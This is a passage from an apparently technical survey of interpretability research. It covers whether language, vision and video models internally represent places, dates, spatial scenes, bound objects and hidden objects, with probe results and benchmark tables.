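Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test by holding out one country at a time from the probe's training data. They measured the proximity error, which is the share of places whose predicted positions fall closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, holding out each place's country raised the average error for world places from 0.071 to 0.164. Holding out whole states raised the error for US places from 0.121 to 0.188, and holding out whole boroughs raised it for New York places from 0.262 to 0.433, which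 is not far from chance.

So country labels alone cannot explain the world map, but these results are far from showing that the network has coordinates. The probes tended to place a country left out of their training in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has its own coordinate system and that the probe memorises how to convert it into ours. They concede that labels for larger regions might produce the same pattern. For example, if the network marks both Portugal and Spain as "Iberian", a probe trained on Spain can place Portugal roughly correctly.

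Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, which takes away much of this regional help. Every representation in the comparison then did worse than guessing the average position of the held-out places, with R² between −0.94 and −0.22 for the language models. The test is harsh because even a map with the right shape scores below zero if its scale or centre is far enough off.

The map is also poor within countries. After subtracting each country's average, Barenholtz found that the correlation between predicted and true position in the 7-billion-parameter model was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But when Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a country label could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The network apparently holds some information about where in its country a place lies, but in a form that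 a probe for world position mostly misses.

The results are somewhat better for dates. Holding out a whole century raised the largest model's proximity error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119. The centuries seem to lie in order along a line, so a probe can infer a missing one from its neighbours. Probes do worse with larger gaps. When Barenholtz held out a fifth of the figures at a time, in blocks of consecutive death years, the smaller model's R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19. Within a century, no representation ordered people meaningfully, with correlations of 0.12 at most.

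### Space neurons and time neurons

To test whether the network uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found several whose activation tracks location or date across every type of name in the relevant datasets. The activation of one "time neuron" in the smallest Llama-2 model has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They gave the model a sentence saying that a given work by a given artist "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values. The predicted decade changed for all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book), which is direct evidence that the model uses the information, though from a very small sample.

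They also set individual neurons to zero and listed the ten Wikipedia passages where this worsened the model's predictions most for each neuron. In a passage that describes Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, switching off one space neuron raised the loss on the word "Europe" by 1.97. Loss is normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct word, so that probability fell to about a seventh of its former value (e^−1.97 ≈ 0.14). For a second space neuron, nearly all of the ten passages were about climate. This could be because the neuron represents latitude, which helps to predict climate, or because it simply marks tropical places. For the two time neurons, the affected words were mostly in the titles of songs and albums, which depend on much more than the date. Since these are the ten worst cases for each neuron, the typical effect may be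 small.

### Geography from word counts

Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that the Llama-2 maps are "learned" in their sense, because statistics on which words occur together already contain rough geography.

Programs like Word2Vec and GloVe assign each word a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, fitted so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. A word has the same vector in every sentence, and no network processes the place name. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed for the coordinates of 3,527 cities and found Word2Vec about as good as the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. All of them were typically off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute these poor results to the size of the models, the largest of which was about 200 times smaller than their own.

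They did not try word vectors on their own data, but Barenholtz later did. One comparison uses a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, fitted to the words around links to that article, so that places with the same name do not get mixed up. The table covers the places and people that have such a vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death |
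|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the words of the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors have an unfair advantage because they come with the right place or person already identified, while a language model has to identify it from the name. Still, they reach an R² of about 0.8 without any processing of the name. For dates, they do nearly as well as Llama-2. For places, they match Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large.

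The words that indicate a place's location are often ordinary. The vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why counts of this kind should contain maps and calendars. The months are the easiest case. Suppose that how often two months occur together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the number of months between them. April and May then stand in the same relation as October and November. A table of co-occurrences with this symmetry breaks down into sine and cosine waves that run around the year, and word vectors fitted to it take the form

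(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …), with θ = 2πm/12

for month number m. The amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on shrink as the waves get faster, so the first two numbers dominate, and they trace a circle. Years do not wrap around, and for them the same reasoning gives a bent line. For places it gives slow waves across a map. A weighted sum of enough such waves approximates a straight slope from south to north, which is all that a linear probe for latitude needs.

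The predictions match word vectors trained on Wikipedia and, to a good approximation, the activations of large language models. The months still formed a circle in the right order even after Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. Many other words are seasonal, so words like "ski" and "beach" still hint at where December and August belong in the year.

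The maps are still geographical. People mention places together partly because the places are close together, so text that records these mentions also partly records distances. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the network has worked something out. Llama-2's smaller errors in kilometres are better evidence, though Barenholtz notes that they too might come from richer word associations.

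### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the predicted circles in language models by grouping similar features of sparse autoencoders. In both GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months lie on circles in the right order. In Mistral, phrases such as "very late on Monday" fall between Monday and Tuesday, as expected if the circle represents continuous time.

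They then gave three models calendar problems of the form "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems, and Mistral solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved 8 and 10, roughly what guessing would give, so it has the circles but can't use them to solve these problems.

For the two capable models, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe that maps the activations at the word for the starting day, numbered α, to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7) on a circle. They moved that point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activations with their average over all the problems. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations at that word with those from a problem about the other day. The position on the circle was evidently enough to determine which starting day the network used.

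*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months and weekdays by ordinary addition rather than by rotation around a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the network computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. Most of this computation happens in 28 neurons in a single layer, and the same neurons add weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

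The evidence comes from transplanting activations between problems. Activations from "6+8=" make the model answer "February" when asked about months, and activations from a question about six months after August make it complete a sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Problems whose sums are 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but their activations produce different numbers when transplanted. Even when the model got the month wrong, as with twenty months after October, 63% of transplants produced the correct sum. The circular representation of the answer month can be read from the activations only several layers after the addition.

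The two studies are compatible if the circle identifies the starting day but is not used in the addition. The same mechanism works for months, weekdays and hours, but it works equally well for plain numbers. It is therefore a mechanism for quantities, and nothing found in it so far is specific to time.

### Scenes described in text

Rome's position is fixed, so a network can learn it during training, but the network has to work out the position of a cup in a story from the text. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small Llama 3.2 model does this, using descriptions such as "The cup is above the table" with 61 objects and six relations.

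Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. Tehenan and colleagues then tested whether the relations combine like directions in space, so that "below" is the reverse of "above", and "above and to the left" is the sum of "above" and "left". In the full activations, the fit was loose. For diagonals in a plane, the sum pointed on average 67° away from the true direction. The average angle fell to 6° after they reduced the activations to the three dimensions that best captured the relations.

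To test whether the model uses these directions, they asked it where the object was and added one of the directions to its activations just before it answered. Out of 100 cases for each direction, the answer matched the added direction in all 100 for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind".

These results are weaker than they look. Each description contains the relation word, so a probe can succeed if the network only retains the word "above". Similarly, the intervention adds an "above" direction right before the answer, which may just make the word "above" more likely. A network could pass all these tests by encoding which spatial words are opposites, without representing the layout of the scene. A better test would move the cup and then ask about another object whose position depends on it, such as a book described as lying to the left of the cup.

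### Depth in pictures

A network trained on flat images can represent depth only by inferring it. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for depth in Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. A linear probe could read a rough depth map from the network's activations at an early step, when a person would still see little but noise in the picture. When the researchers edited the activations to move the foreground, it moved in the finished picture, so the network uses this information.

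Image encoders vary in how well they represent space. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani et al., 2024) found that depth and the slant of surfaces could be read from several of them. The results were clearest for DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and much weaker for CLIP, which learned to match images to captions. But the encoders were bad at recognising the same point on an object from a very different angle. They seem to represent the distances visible from one viewpoint rather than a three-dimensional layout that stays fixed as the camera moves.

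### Maps for finding the way

The case for an internal map is stronger when a network's task requires one. Wijmans and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, used reward to train blind agents to reach a given point in simulated buildings. The agents sensed only their own movement. Their memory was a set of activations passed from each step to the next, and its design did not favour maps. They still reached the target about 95% of the time in unfamiliar buildings.

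A decoder could use an agent's memory to reconstruct a rough floor plan of the area the agent had crossed. More convincingly, a second agent that started with a copy of this memory made the same journey by a shorter route that skipped the first agent's detours. The memory therefore held information about the space that an agent could use, not just a record of moves. Li and colleagues consider such maps closely related to the mental maps of animals.

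Rats have neurons that help them map space. Place cells fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and grid cells fire at many spots arranged in a triangular lattice. *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino et al., 2018) trained a network to track its position from its speed and turns, and some of the network's units developed grid-like patterns. This suggested that grids are a natural solution for tracking one's own movement.

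In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) disputed this after training many such networks under different settings. Most learned to track position well, but few developed grids. The patterns depended on how the researchers had encoded position in the training target, especially the exact shape of the simulated place cells that the network had to predict. In a reply, Sorscher and colleagues argued that their theory had already predicted which targets would produce grids, and that the failures therefore confirmed it.

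Both sides agree that the training target matters, but they disagree about whether the targets that produce grids are reasonable or contrived. The mathematics resembles that of the months. If the similarity of two positions in the target depends only on the distance between them, the network's best compression of the target consists of waves, and a few waves that cross each other form a lattice. Networks without grids also track position, so the lack of a grid is not evidence that a network has no map. The presence of a grid may tell us more about the training target than about what navigation requires.

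Vafa and colleagues' study of taxi routes shows that a language model can navigate well without a coherent map. The model, whose directions in Manhattan became much less reliable when the researchers closed a few streets, was trained on sequences of turns from New York taxi journeys. Nearly all of its predicted turns were legal, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from its activations. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes included streets that do not exist, some running in impossible directions or passing over other streets. The model also often failed to treat two routes to the same intersection as leading to the same place.

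This network's activations therefore contained its position, but the network did not consistently represent how positions connect. This inconsistency came partly from the routes it was trained on. A version trained on random walks through the same streets did considerably better on the consistency tests. Random walks include pointless turns that efficient journeys leave out.

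## Do vision models group parts into objects?

If a picture shows a red square and a blue circle, a network has to bind each colour to the right shape. This is the binding problem in vision, and it gets harder when the objects look alike. In a photograph of two zebras, both animals have the same parts, and often only position shows which head goes with which legs.

People have to solve this problem too. The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that we attend to one location at a time and combine the features we find there. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) explains that people who miss this step are prone to "illusory conjunctions", such as seeing a blue circle and a red square when the picture shows a red circle and a blue square.

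The image encoders in this section are vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of square patches and compute a separate list of activations for each one. DINOv2, for example, divides an image of 518 by 518 pixels into 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches. In each layer the patches exchange information through attention. Every patch has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers computed from its activations. For each patch, the layer compares the patch's query with the keys of all the patches, turns the results into weights, and updates the patch's activations using the weighted average of all the values. The network also gives each patch information about its position, because otherwise two identical patches would have identical activations in every layer.

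A zebra usually covers many patches, so if the network represents it as one object, it must do so through some relation between those patches.

### Asking about pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for this relation directly. They call it IsSameObject, and it holds between two patches that belong to the same object. They trained several probes to detect it from the two patches' activations, x and y, using photographs with labelled objects.

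Their linear probe computes σ(w·x + w·y + b) for patches x and y, where σ turns a score into a probability. Both patches get the same weights because their order doesn't matter. Such a probe cannot distinguish pairs of patches on the same zebra from pairs that span two zebras. Suppose w·x equals p for patches on the first zebra and q for patches on the second. Leaving out the constant b, a pair from the first zebra scores 2p, a pair from the second scores 2q, and a mixed pair scores p + q. The mixed score is exactly halfway between the other two, so no threshold puts both kinds of same-zebra pair on one side and the mixed pairs on the other.

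The quadratic probe multiplies the activations of one patch by those of the other:

σ(xᵀWy + b), where xᵀWy = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ

If an activation is +1 on the first zebra and −1 on the second, the product of its values in two patches is +1 when both patches show the same zebra and −1 when they show different ones. A "diagonal" version of the probe only multiplies each activation by its counterpart in the other patch, which would be enough if a few specialised activations carried the information. The full version can multiply any activation in one patch by any activation in the other. We can also write its matrix as W = W₁ᵀW₂, where W₁ and W₂ each convert a patch's activations into a much shorter list. The probe then compares the two lists, much as attention compares a query with a key.

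The last type is the pointwise probe, which classifies each patch separately. For two patches, it estimates the probabilities p(c) and q(c) that each belongs to class c, such as "dog" or "chair". It then computes Σ p(c)q(c), the chance that two independent class guesses, one drawn from each distribution, agree. Another version uses individual objects instead of classes.

The full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards. Its advantage over the diagonal probe suggests that the information is spread over many activations, and its advantage over the class probe suggests that the network encodes more than what kind of thing each patch shows.

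### What does 90.2% mean?

The table shows the quadratic probe's accuracy at the best layer of each of four large encoders. A baseline that always answers "different" is right for 72.6% of pairs, and the last column shows the proportion by which the probe reduces that baseline's errors.

| Encoder | Training objective | Accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | give matching outputs for different views of an image | 90.2% | 64% |
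| Supervised | label the main object in an image | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | match images to captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| Masked autoencoder | reconstruct hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

Out of 1,000 pairs, 726 come from different objects and 274 from the same object. Always answering "different" would therefore produce 274 errors, while the probe on DINOv2-Large makes 98. That is a real improvement, but the accuracy does not show how many of the 98 errors are on same-object pairs. If all of them were, the probe would recognise only 176 of the 274 same-object pairs, or 64%.

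A rule that applies a single threshold to the distance between the two patches' activations gets 77.16%, more than the quadratic probe gets on the masked autoencoder. The average also includes many easy pairs, such as a patch of dog and a patch of lamp, so it is weak evidence about harder pairs such as patches from the two zebras.

### Identical cars

To test how models handle similar-looking objects, Li, Salehi and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches by surface appearance. In the middle layers it grouped them by individual object, and towards the final layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one. The position of a patch also became harder to read near the final layers. The network may discard positions once it has used them, which would make identical cars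 hard to tell apart because they differ only in position.

In another image, they lined up four identical cars so that the patch grid divided each one in the same way. They subtracted the activations of each patch on the first car from those of the matching patches on the other three. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of those three cars. But a network that encoded only the position of each patch could produce the same clusters, since each car is shifted from the first by a fixed amount.

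They also tested whether the network depends on the signal. At layer 18 of 24, they used the probe to isolate the part of each patch's activations that carries IsSameObject, and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. Then they retrained simple classifiers to mark out objects, and measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area. Shuffling reduced the overlap from 44.1% to 39.2% for kinds of object, and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. It also raised the loss on DINOv2's main training objective by 9%. When they instead gave every patch the average signal of its true object, the overlap for individual objects rose from 35.1% to 37.0%.

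These effects are moderate and in the expected direction. But they were measured against the intact network, not against an equally large shuffle of something unrelated, so some of the damage may come from shuffling in general. Li, Salehi and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

### Does the signal fade with distance?

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the network groups two patches of the same object less reliably when they are far apart. If it represented each object as a unit, two patches of a bus should count as belonging together at any distance. Singal trained the same kind of probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. Its accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. A probe that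 always answered "same" would score 100% on these pairs, so the drop in accuracy is more informative than the accuracy at any one size.

Distance seems to explain most of the fall. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the average probability that the probe gave to "same object" was 0.74 for patches less than 3 patch-widths apart, whatever the size of the object. Within the largest objects it dropped to 0.50 for patches at least 22 apart. Singal describes the decline by

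P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance between the patches. The first term shrinks to 37% of its value with every additional distance λ, and c is the level at which the curve flattens out. On a second collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. CLIP gave a similar curve.

The constant c may reflect the class of the objects. When two patches came from different objects of the same class, the probe correctly classified them as different 12 to 13 percentage points less often than when the objects belonged to different classes. Matching the pairs for distance or object size left this gap almost unchanged. Visual similarity explains only part of the gap, because a rule based on activation similarity had a gap of 5 to 6 points. So the signal partly reflects whether two patches come from the same class of object, as well as whether they come from the same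 object.

Other results fit the idea of an object better. The probe grouped a part with its whole as often as it grouped two patches of the whole. It also grouped patches of partly hidden objects no worse than patches of fully visible objects of the same size.

Singal concedes that some decay is unsurprising, since neighbouring patches tend to have similar activations. The value of λ changes with the probe and with how the distances are grouped, and straight-line distance is a poor measure for curved or elongated objects. The study also has no causal test, so the decay might come from how attention works, how the network encodes position, or the shapes of objects in its training images. Singal suggests disturbing the position information as a next step.

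The probe may also cause the decay. Singal balanced the numbers of same-object and different-object pairs in training, but not their distances. Since patches of one object are usually closer together than patches of two objects, a probe that can read position will do better if it treats distant patches as less likely to belong to the same object. Singal found the decay with three types of probe and concludes that it comes from the network, but all three were trained on such pairs, so they could share this bias.

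### Two zebras at equal distances

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) controls for the distance between patches. It compares pairs of patches from the same object with pairs from two objects of the same class, using equal numbers of each at every distance and direction. The score is the chance that a random same-object pair ranks above a random different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. When the pairs aren't matched for distance and direction, ranking them by closeness alone gives 0.79.

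With the matching, the similarity of the patches' activations scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight encoders. Comparisons from inside the attention mechanism did better, and the best one in each encoder scored between 0.62 and 0.81. These comparisons involve no trained probe, though the researchers used labelled images to select the best layers and attention heads, which are the separate attention computations that run side by side in a layer. The masked autoencoder had the highest score, although Li, Salehi and colleagues and Singal had found almost no binding signal in such a network. They had looked at the patches' activations and not inside individual heads, so their negative result applies only to those activations.

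In the selected heads, patches of the same object tend to take in information from the same region of the image. The average position of that region is their "address". In DINOv2, comparing patches by address distinguished different body parts of one person from the same parts on different people with a score of 0.935, while comparing them by activation scored 0.651. When the researchers pasted two identical zebras into a scene, each had its own address. Moving one zebra shifted its address by 4.7 patches on average and the other's by about 1.

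An intervention shows that the head uses this information. The researchers isolated the part of a query that determines which region a patch attends to. In each of 215 photographs, they took this part from a patch on person B and put it into the query of a patch on person A. On a scale from −1 (all attention on A) to +1 (all on B), the head's average score rose from −0.50 to +0.22, while random changes of the same size left it at −0.49. Two selected heads in later layers still favoured A, so the edit did not reassign the patch to B throughout the network.

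### Is a group of patches an object?

Representing an object takes more than linking patches. A model also has to represent that all the parts belong together (unity), where the object ends (boundaries), and that it remains the same individual when its position or appearance changes (identity).

A signal that fades with distance could still be enough to group a whole object. Suppose a train covers 30 patches in a row and the network links only patches up to 8 apart. A program that followed the links from patch to patch would recover the whole train. But if a second train stood right behind the first, the program would include it too unless the links stopped at the boundary between them. That is difficult for a signal that doesn't reliably distinguish objects of the same class.

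The evidence that vision models use boundaries to group parts is mixed. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained probes on images of two identical blobs, then scrambled the patches so that the outlines no longer joined up. The probes usually became less accurate but stayed well above chance, so continuous outlines are one cue among several. Some attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, respond to outlines that continue smoothly between patches. Ablating the five most sensitive heads often harmed binding more for whole blobs than for scrambled ones. By contrast, four-month-olds in Kellman and Spelke's rod experiment needed to see the rod's visible ends move together, which a still image cannot show.

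The addresses don't give clean boundaries either. Grouping patches by the part of the query that sets their address separated objects of the same class much better than grouping them by their final activations (0.615 versus 0.289, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But these scores cover only patches in labelled objects. On whole images, the method broke the background into pieces and drew imperfect outlines.

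The two zebras show that the network can distinguish identical things in a single image. It does so by location, which alone cannot show that a zebra is the same one after it has moved. Infants expect a ball to move as a whole and a pile of sand not to, but none of these tests measures whether the network predicts the same. The encoders group parts of an image in ways that often match human labels, but grouping is only one ingredient of the category of object.

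An object also has to have properties of its own. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much an encoder knows about which colour goes with which shape. Let O list which of 64 coloured shapes are present in an image, and let Z be the activations. The share of binding information in Z is

1 − H(O | Z) / H(O)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the list before looking at Z, measured in bits, and H(O | Z) is what remains afterwards. For images of 18 shapes, H(O) was 39.9 bits. Probes on all the patches of DINOv2-Large recovered 92.2% of this information. From the single list of activations in which the network summarises the whole image, they recovered only 48.5%.

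Huang and colleagues also trained a probe that reused the same weights for "red" in every red shape and for "square" in every square. It lost just 2.4 bits compared with a probe that had separate weights for each combination. This is some evidence that the network represents coloured shapes in a common format, which a general category would need. But the study measures what a probe can decode, not whether the network uses that information.

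### Binding errors in practice

CLIP can represent which properties belong to which object without making good use of that information. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene, its numerical summary of the scene, is roughly the sum of one part for each object. When they subtracted one object's part and added another's, probes could decode the edited scene from the result. Yet when CLIP matches images to captions, it often behaves as if each were an unordered list of concepts. It has trouble telling whether a square is red or blue, for example, when the scene contains both colours. The researchers suggest that CLIP's image and text encoders learn each combination separately, so their embeddings don't match for combinations they have not seen.

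Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, make similar errors. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trace these errors to overlapping codes. In Qwen2.5-VL, the activations for a green T resemble those for other green letters and other Ts. Such a code can represent new combinations efficiently, but it makes similar objects interfere with each other. When the model searched for a target among many letters, its attention went mainly to letters that shared the target's colour or shape. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) also links errors in visual search to the similarity between a model's internal codes for different concepts.

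Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to count objects. One answered directly, and the other first listed the coordinates, shape and colour of each object in turn. They trained both on images with at most 10 objects. On images with 11 to 15, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%, while the listing version still did well. On real photographs the listing version generalised better, but both had trouble even with numbers of objects they had seen in training. Much of the difficulty apparently lies in handling many objects at once, which fits Treisman's account of human vision.

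Image generators face the reverse task of giving each object the properties named in a prompt. *FineGRAIN* (2025) lists the binding of colour, shape and texture among their failure modes, with test prompts such as a red sheep driving a white car. *SANEval* (2026) scores generators by the number of objects in the prompt:

| Generator | Property | One object | More than ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | colour | 0.62 | 0.45 |
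| Imagen 3.0 | colour | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| GPT Image 1 | shape | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Imagen 3.0 | shape | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Scores are low even with one object, when there is no second object to confuse it with, so the table measures more than binding. The drop in scores as the number of objects grows is better evidence about binding, though prompts with more objects are also harder in other ways.

*MultiBind* (2026) tests for mix-ups directly in images with several people. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 swapped faces in 17.1% of cases and OmniGen2 in 18.2%. GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro kept each person's appearance intact more than 94% of the time, so the problem varies widely between generators.

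*DifFRACT* (2026) traces such errors to particular internal features in one image generator. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", features for red in the text had a weak influence on the part of the network that made the cup blue. Amplifying them turned the cup red for three of five random starting points. For the other two, these features were not part of the computation, and amplifying them coloured the background while the cup stayed blue.

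## Do video models keep track of objects they cannot see?

A network can group the patches of a zebra using what those patches show. If the zebra walks behind a wall, the current image no longer shows it, so a model with object permanence has to keep information about the zebra from earlier frames and, if the zebra was moving, update its position. This makes permanence a harder test of the category "object" than grouping. Permanence also comes closer to the principle of continuity that Spelke attributes to infants, because that principle says objects move on unbroken paths, including where nobody can see them.

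A correct prediction does not show that a model has object permanence. When a ball rolls behind a screen, the model might represent the ball the whole time, or it might forecast the ball's entire path while the ball is still visible. The difference matters once the ball stays hidden for longer than the model can forecast.

### Predicting activations instead of pixels

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests V-JEPA, a video encoder from Meta. V-JEPA is trained on clips of 16 frames, about three seconds long, with the same large blocks of the picture hidden in every frame. An encoder f turns the visible parts into activations. A second encoder g receives the full clip, and a predictor p learns to predict g's activations for the hidden blocks from f's activations alone.

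Training adjusts f and p to reduce the absolute differences between prediction and target. The parameters of g are a slow-moving average of those of f. If g were also trained to reduce the error, both encoders could bring it to zero by giving every video the same activations. Because the targets are activations, the network can leave out details it cannot predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

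To measure surprise, Garrido and colleagues give the trained network C frames and let it predict the next M. The surprise at frame t is

Sₜ = ‖p(f(Vₜ:ₜ₊C)) − g(Vₜ:ₜ₊C₊M)‖₁

where V is the video and only g's activations for the M later frames count. They compute this for windows that start at every second frame and average the results over the video. The model passes a pair of videos if the impossible one has the higher average.

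Surprise is only slightly higher for impossible videos than for possible ones. In one set of permanence tests, it averaged 0.560 for the possible videos and just 0.0078 more for their impossible partners. Surprise varied about twice as much among the possible videos themselves (a standard deviation of 0.016), so the method depends on comparing closely matched pairs. To judge a video on its own, the researchers used its highest surprise, which depends less on how hard the whole scene is to predict.

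### Brief disappearances in simple scenes

The first of the three test sets, IntPhys, contains pairs of simulated videos matched at the pixel level. Each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in another, so a model cannot succeed by always giving the same outcome a higher surprise score. GRASP is also simulated and covers ten properties, but it was designed for judging single videos, and untrained networks can get some of its pairs right by responding to irrelevant differences between the videos. InfLevel-lab contains real videos and covers three properties.

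The largest V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. The table breaks down the results for a smaller version, averaged over five training runs, and compares them with those of 20 untrained networks.

| Test set | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
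| IntPhys | constant shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel-lab | object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA had no reliable advantage on constant colour, collisions or solidity (objects do not pass through each other) in GRASP, or on gravity and solidity in InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab failures are weak evidence about V-JEPA's understanding of physics, because those tests depend on information from an earlier clip, such as whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA's memory is too short to retain it.

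Garrido and colleagues ran the same tests on VideoMAEv2, which resembles V-JEPA but predicts missing pixels, and on two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did only slightly better than untrained networks. The language models answer in text and give no prediction error, so Garrido's team showed them both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics. The larger Qwen2-VL model often gave the two answers nearly equal probability. The researchers conclude that a network can acquire such expectations by predicting in a learned activation space, without anyone building them in.

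The most relevant cases for object permanence are those where the impossible event happens out of sight. On IntPhys's private test set, Garrido and colleagues compared the largest V-JEPA with people who judged one video at a time. When an object appeared or vanished in plain view, V-JEPA's error rate was 8.0% and people's was 18.0%. When this happened behind a screen, the rates were 28.1% and 30.0%. For objects that jumped between places behind a screen, they were 43.9% and 47.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When videos were instead compared in matched pairs by average surprise, V-JEPA made errors on fewer than 1% of pairs, even when the event was out of sight.

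However, V-JEPA keeps nothing from one window to the next, and on IntPhys a window covers about two seconds. On GRASP and InfLevel-lab, the researchers chose whichever context length gave the best score for each property, but fixing the context at two frames lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly. They suggest that forecasting a ball that is still visible may be easier for the model than remembering one that disappeared earlier in the context. If so, V-JEPA passes these tests more by forecasting than by keeping track of hidden objects.

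### Longer disappearances in realistic scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It contains 1,416 realistic videos, made with a game engine, about permanence, continuity, solidity and whether objects keep their shape and structure. In every scene, something goes out of sight, either behind an obstacle or because the camera moves, and it often stays hidden longer than in the older test sets. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original IntPhys, the main part of IntPhys 2, and a further part whose answers Bordes and colleagues did not publish.

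| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, unpublished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The predictors' success on simple scenes did not carry over to more complex ones. The true gap between people and the video predictors is probably larger than the measured one, because people judged single videos while the predictors had the easier task of comparing pairs. The main-set figures also come from each model's best run out of about a dozen.

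V-JEPA did better on permanence alone, scoring 63% with a fixed camera and 68% with a moving one, while people scored 100% and 99%. But Bordes and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each of these small subsets, and they advise caution about the results. They suspect that the longer disappearances partly explain the low scores. The scenes are also more cluttered, so a model might fail because it never represented the object properly.

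On the original IntPhys, Cosmos did nearly as well as V-JEPA 2. Cosmos predicts in an activation space designed for generating images, and Bordes and colleagues class it with the pixel predictors. Its score therefore qualifies the earlier comparison with pixel prediction, since a model can evidently succeed on brief disappearances without V-JEPA's training method. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that a more recent model of the same family scored 57.8% on GRASP, well below V-JEPA's 66%, though under a different protocol.

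### What the surprise responds to

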